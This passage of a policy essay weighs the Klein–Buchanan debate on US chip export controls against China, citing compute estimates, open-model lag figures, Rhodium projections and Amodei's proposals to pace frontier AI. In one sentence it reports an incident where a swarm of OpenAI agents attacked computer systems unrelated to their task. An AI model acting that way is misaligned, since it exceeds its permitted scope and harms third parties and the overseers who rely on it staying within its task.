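The criticism was fair, because the administration had restricted chip exports to China before it understood everything, yet wanted to know more before adopting policies that would affect American companies or workers. Klein's 2023 list of proposals, which covered interpretability, security and liability, was longer than what Buchanan offered him. But Klein later moved somewhat toward Buchanan's position. On *The Last Invention*, he said there was too much uncertainty for policy to be a full answer yet, and he recommended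 starting with present problems, such as whether children should use AI companions.

### Vance's speech and the nuclear example

Three weeks before the Buchanan interview came out, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that governments were usually too self-conscious and risk-averse about new technology. After Klein played a clip, Buchanan said he agreed with much of the rest of the speech but didn't think safety and opportunity were fundamentally in tension. He said early American railroads had so many crashes that people were reluctant to use them, and that air brakes, block signaling and standard track widths helped the industry grow.

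Klein's counterargument was nuclear power, a technology that any country might have wanted to lead in. A series of accidents, most of which killed few people, frightened the public, and governments responded with so much regulation that, in the industry's advocates' view, it never had a chance to develop. Klein said that powerful AI systems were also bound to go wrong and "go weird," and he asked what rules would make people comfortable carrying on afterward.

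Klein also thought Vance was right to say in his speech that people don't talk enough about AI's opportunities, and he added that governments weren't preparing for them. If AI produces many more promising drug candidates, for instance, slow clinical trials will hold them up. But he called Buchanan too diplomatic about the difference between the two administrations. As Klein saw it, Trump's team believed it was better to break things and fix them than to move too slowly.

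Klein returned to the subject in December 2025, when *The Last Invention* asked him about the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who uses the history of nuclear power to argue against regulating AI. Klein agrees that governments overregulated nuclear energy, but he blames the disasters. He said that after Chernobyl and Fukushima, people hit the brakes without weighing costs and benefits. He expected Andreessen to be a decelerationist "in practice", because a technology with few rules is more likely to have an accident that shuts it down.

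A country that skimps on safety to stay ahead may have an accident, then lose its lead because the public turns against the technology. This is a stronger argument against a reckless race than Klein made it seem in his conversation with Buchanan. The Fukushima accident froze nuclear energy in Japan even though, as Klein noted, the country had strong geopolitical reasons to use it. Klein thought a complete halt to AI was unlikely because people use it for many ordinary things.

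### China as an argument about America

Two months after the Buchanan interview, Klein and his co-author Derek Thompson appeared on Schneider's podcast, ChinaTalk, in *Could America pursue an abundance agenda without the threat of the PRC?* Schneider began by citing the Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had said on Klein's show that he was always writing about America, even from China, and used China as his "permanent Sputnik," a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science. Schneider asked what people lose when they treat China as a rhetorical device.

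Klein said he did not understand China, but he did understand how it influenced American politics, where he said the return of industrial policy was "100% about China." He thought American policymakers didn't understand China either, and that much of what they believed about it could prove dangerously wrong. He was "not a dove," but he was not convinced that ever harsher policies were working, or that anyone was checking whether they were. On AI, he asked whether the race was doing any good. He thought anyone who cared about safety should worry that both countries were willing to disregard other concerns to reach usable AGI first.

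Schneider objected that Klein's show had leaned toward one side of the field, though he estimated that about 90 percent of China specialists were on the other. He wanted listeners to take Chinese ideology seriously, and he saw at least a 25 percent chance that Beijing would have a deeply Leninist and expansionist government in the coming decades. Klein pointed out that he had also interviewed Buchanan and Sullivan. He then asked how Schneider would change American trade policy if he understood Beijing's aims better, but Schneider gave no specific answer.

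Klein's question also applies to the chip controls, since nobody can tell whether they are working without knowing their goal. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, told Wiblin in 2025 that there was very little agreement on what the controls were for. She thought this was partly because "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support without a clear goal.

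Klein objects to racing China on AI, but not to competing with China in general. He told Schneider that competition with China was a fundamental motive for much of *Abundance*, which argues that America must build and invent faster. He himself wants the rivalry to push Americans to build more housing and clean energy, but he fears its effect on AI. These positions are consistent, since a badly planned apartment block does not endanger people in other countries.

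His later comments on *The Last Invention* were more pessimistic. He said policymakers have three goals for AI: "Make it fast, make it safe, make it ours." In his view, beating China always takes priority, partly because policymakers have decided that an American AI is a safe one, so they tend to reject any safety measure that would slow it down. Klein said the alignment problem, researchers' term for the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, was "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations," because companies and governments will try to beat each other first and think about humanity second.

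Despite his doubts about the race, Klein said he did not find a halt to AI development plausible "or even necessarily desirable." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone and wants governments to impose a halt, had recently been a guest on Klein's show. Klein was also surprised that the Trump administration was selling advanced chips to China, because he had thought that if it believed in anything, it believed in holding back China's progress. He attributed the sales to how easily corporate leaders sway Trump, but did not say whether he would have blocked them.

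## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival American systems with far less computing power. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Six weeks later, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein asked Buchanan which assumptions people should rethink because of DeepSeek. He also raised an argument from Lina Khan and others on the left that DeepSeek had discredited the American approach of having a few giant companies build giant data centers.

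Buchanan thought the media had overreacted to DeepSeek's R1. The White House had been watching the company since late 2023 and considered its engineers extremely talented. But R1 only added reasoning to V3, the model released a month earlier, and nobody expected that step to take much compute. He was also encouraged that DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's biggest obstacle was getting advanced chips, not money or talent. DeepSeek had bought some of its chips legally and apparently smuggled others, and Buchanan wanted to "tighten the screws."

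Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had already argued at greater length that DeepSeek made the controls more important. He estimates in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models, a gap equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost. So it could have cost an eighth as much as American models of a year earlier and still been on trend. Companies use such savings to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips, which makes every chip more valuable.

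Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. He thought that smugglers could hide a trade of that size but not one of $100 billion, and that well-enforced controls could therefore keep China from getting millions of chips.

### A wide gap in chips, a narrow one in models

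Amodei was right that Chinese chipmakers would not catch up soon. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out how many Huawei chips that power would run. They estimate that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

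One data center could be unrepresentative, but total production is just as lopsided. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because the controls limit what it most needs to grow.

The gap in models is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the meantime. DeepSeek's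 R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. Chinese developers have therefore narrowed the gap since Klein asked his question, at least on this index.

Chinese models are further behind in hacking, which was Buchanan's first example of why the lead matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that Moonshot claimed Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

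Even so, the lag is shorter than the difference in chips would suggest. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American policy, estimates that the United States will have six or seven times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. If a Chinese lab had a sixth of an American lab's compute, and training costs fell at Amodei's estimated rate of fourfold a year, the Chinese lab would need about 15 months to reach the American lab's present level, or about 10 if it also doubled its compute every year. This calculation is crude because companies divide their compute among many uses, but the actual lag is less than a third of even the lower figure.

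### How Chinese developers stay close

Part of the explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American systems. Distillation would explain why Chinese models follow American ones so closely without getting ahead, since developers can't copy a model's outputs before they have access to it. A ban on chip sales doesn't stop American technology from reaching China this way.

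Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the computing power they use remotely at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Amodei had argued that China could not smuggle chips on that scale, but much of this renting was legal, so the companies did not have to hide it. He had told Schneider in February 2025 that rented chips worried him less than exported ones because the United States could cut off access instantly, though he wanted it to stop large-scale renting eventually.

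The Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the export rules, then reversed itself in July. In December it approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's National Security Council, called this record incoherent in a debate with Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations.

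Mallaby had supported the controls in a Washington Post essay. *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* shows that by 2026 he had begun to doubt them, because Chinese companies kept producing very good models. He thought a lead of three to six months mattered less than how quickly each country put AI to use. He also doubted that Washington could enforce the rules, saying that only about three officials were assigned to check shipments to China for violations. McGuire admitted that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers. When Mallaby asked if that loophole was bigger than the policy, McGuire said that by now it probably was.

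McGuire said the controls work gradually, like boiling a frog. They were never going to stop a company from building a good model in 2025, he said, but they hurt more as each generation of models takes more chips. Chinese companies say they are short of compute, and he had no doubt that China would have built some of the world's largest data centers without the controls. He thought China could not make up for a US lead of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster.

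McGuire argues persuasively that a short lag doesn't prove the controls failed, since without them China might be level or ahead, and Mallaby's evidence doesn't refute this. But McGuire's account also implies that the lag should grow, and it shrank between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. He can reasonably blame the loopholes, which until November 2026 were large enough to hide whatever effect the controls had.

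### The November rule and the choices after it

A new American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes the loophole for renting American chips in overseas data centers. According to Rhodium Group, it also adds license requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where buyers often divert chips to China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

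Enforcement had been a weak point. Commerce had reportedly paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control office. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other companies and organizations to its restricted list until November 23, after the story had become a scandal.

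Rhodium compares two policies that Trump could now choose. He could make a deal that lets Chinese firms rent compute through the big American cloud companies, or he could enforce the controls strictly and withdraw the H200 licenses. The table shows American compute as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
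|---|---|---|---|
| **Rent through American cloud companies** | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict enforcement** | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The crude calculation above converts a twelvefold gap into a lag of 14 to 21 months, close to the lead that Anthropic has said strict enforcement could lock in. But the table is also consistent with Klein's worry that the controls make China compete harder. If strict enforcement led to fast chip growth in China and the looser policy led to slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under both. Strict enforcement would then have increased the US advantage only for a few years.

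Whether those years justify the drawbacks of export controls depends on when AI becomes dangerous or decisive. Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent one between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

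So far Buchanan has been right about chips, which Chinese companies still cannot make or buy in the quantities they want. But the controls have not yet given the United States the long lead in models that he hoped to use. Chinese models released in late 2027 will be a fairer test of the controls than any so far, provided Washington enforces the new rule. If those models are a year behind American ones, that would show that McGuire was right, while a lag that is still two or three months would suggest that compute is not what holds Chinese labs back.

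Even if Chinese labs fall further behind, it may be impossible to tell which of three American measures was responsible. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Washington and the American labs acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month.

### Three months against a year or two

Buchanan wanted to use the time provided by the lead to work on safety. Amodei described the same idea in his February 2025 conversation with Schneider, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

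Amodei gave a larger figure in September 2026. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. By then, he wrote, AI was helping to build the next generation of AI and progress had become drastically faster. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

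The public lead of 93 days is a quarter of the shorter of those periods. American labs also could not use all 93 days without letting China catch up. If they used a quarter of the lead, as in Amodei's earlier example, they would have about 23 days.

The comparison is not quite fair to Buchanan, because Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs hold back better models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lead is longer than three months. Taking the extra time also need not shorten the lead by the same amount. Chinese developers who learn by copying American models would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did, and an agreement with Beijing could delay both countries without changing the gap between them.

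How American labs have used the lead is easier to judge. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Parekh reports that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is nearly as long as the whole public lead, but it would slow research less than it seems to, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

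Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promised 14 days absurdly short. He compares the promise to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

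Measures that cause less delay would fit within the US lead over China. If safety rules slowed development by 1 or 2 percent, as Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimates, the United States would lose four to seven days a year. His estimate is a good reply to anyone who says that testing or disclosure rules would slow the country too much. It doesn't apply to a year-long pause, which is a different kind of policy and would cause at least 50 times as much delay.

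Amodei's plan also includes something close to the outside audits that Klein had doubts about in 2023. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees, including to the training process, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with some. But he thinks the 2023 calls to slow down, including Klein's, came too early, because models were then so weak that studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

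If Amodei is right, it matters little that Buchanan had no plan for the time he gained in 2022, because the useful work has only recently become possible. His problem is that the lead is short now that labs could use it. Klein is also still right that nothing obliges companies to spend the lead on safety, because the waiting period and the delay are one company's voluntary choices. A law requiring every American lab to wait would change this, but it would be tested when a Chinese model was a few weeks behind and the labs asked Congress to let them skip the wait.

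### Whether controls rule out cooperation

The Geneva talks that Buchanan mentioned to Klein are weak evidence that chip controls leave room for cooperation. Amodei, who did not take part, told Schneider he understood that the Chinese side had shown little interest. He favored trying again, even for an agreement that made things only 10 percent safer. But he thought the two governments would race unless somebody produced very strong evidence that AI endangered them both.

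In September 2026, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the US and China were both voicing concern about the risks while racing to build more powerful models. That month Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei praised the steps.

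A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not make either country build AI more slowly. Still, Beijing's agreement to one after four years of chip controls counts against the strongest version of Klein's worry. But the agreement is not clear support for Buchanan, because it came after Trump had loosened the controls by approving H200 sales and while Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. The November rule, which Rhodium Group calls the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term, came out days before he left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. Whether Beijing keeps using the hotline under the stricter rules will be better evidence than its agreement to set one up.

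People who want more than a hotline disagree about what to do with the controls. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." As Rhodium reconstructs his reasoning, America can risk slowing down only if something slows China too. Lifland would have the United States pause its AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

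In 2025 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued for cooperating with China. In October 2026 Salib proposed using the threat of tighter controls to get both countries to slow down. Unlike the existing controls, a conditional threat gives Beijing something to gain by changing course.

Judging by Rhodium's figures, the threat would give Washington some leverage, because moving from the looser policy to the strict one would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sevenfold to twelvefold. But that leverage shrinks as China's own chip production grows, so Washington would have to use it soon. Washington also gave up some of it in November by closing the rental loophole without asking for anything in return, although it could still offer to reopen the loophole.

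A deal would also need a way for each government to check that the other's labs had slowed down. Mallaby is more hopeful about this than Klein was in 2023 and thinks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might serve as a model. Inspectors might find it easier to monitor a few huge data centers than what researchers do with them. Amodei's embedded evaluators could give both governments some practice at monitoring the researchers, but admitting foreign evaluators would be a much bigger step for a Chinese lab than inviting evaluators in is for an American company.

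Buchanan was right that a government can restrict chips and hold talks at the same time. Klein doubts that a country will agree to slow down if it believes its rival is trying to hold it back. That is a harder case, and nothing the two governments agreed in September tests it. An American offer to ease specific controls in return for limits both sides could verify would test it, even if Beijing refused.
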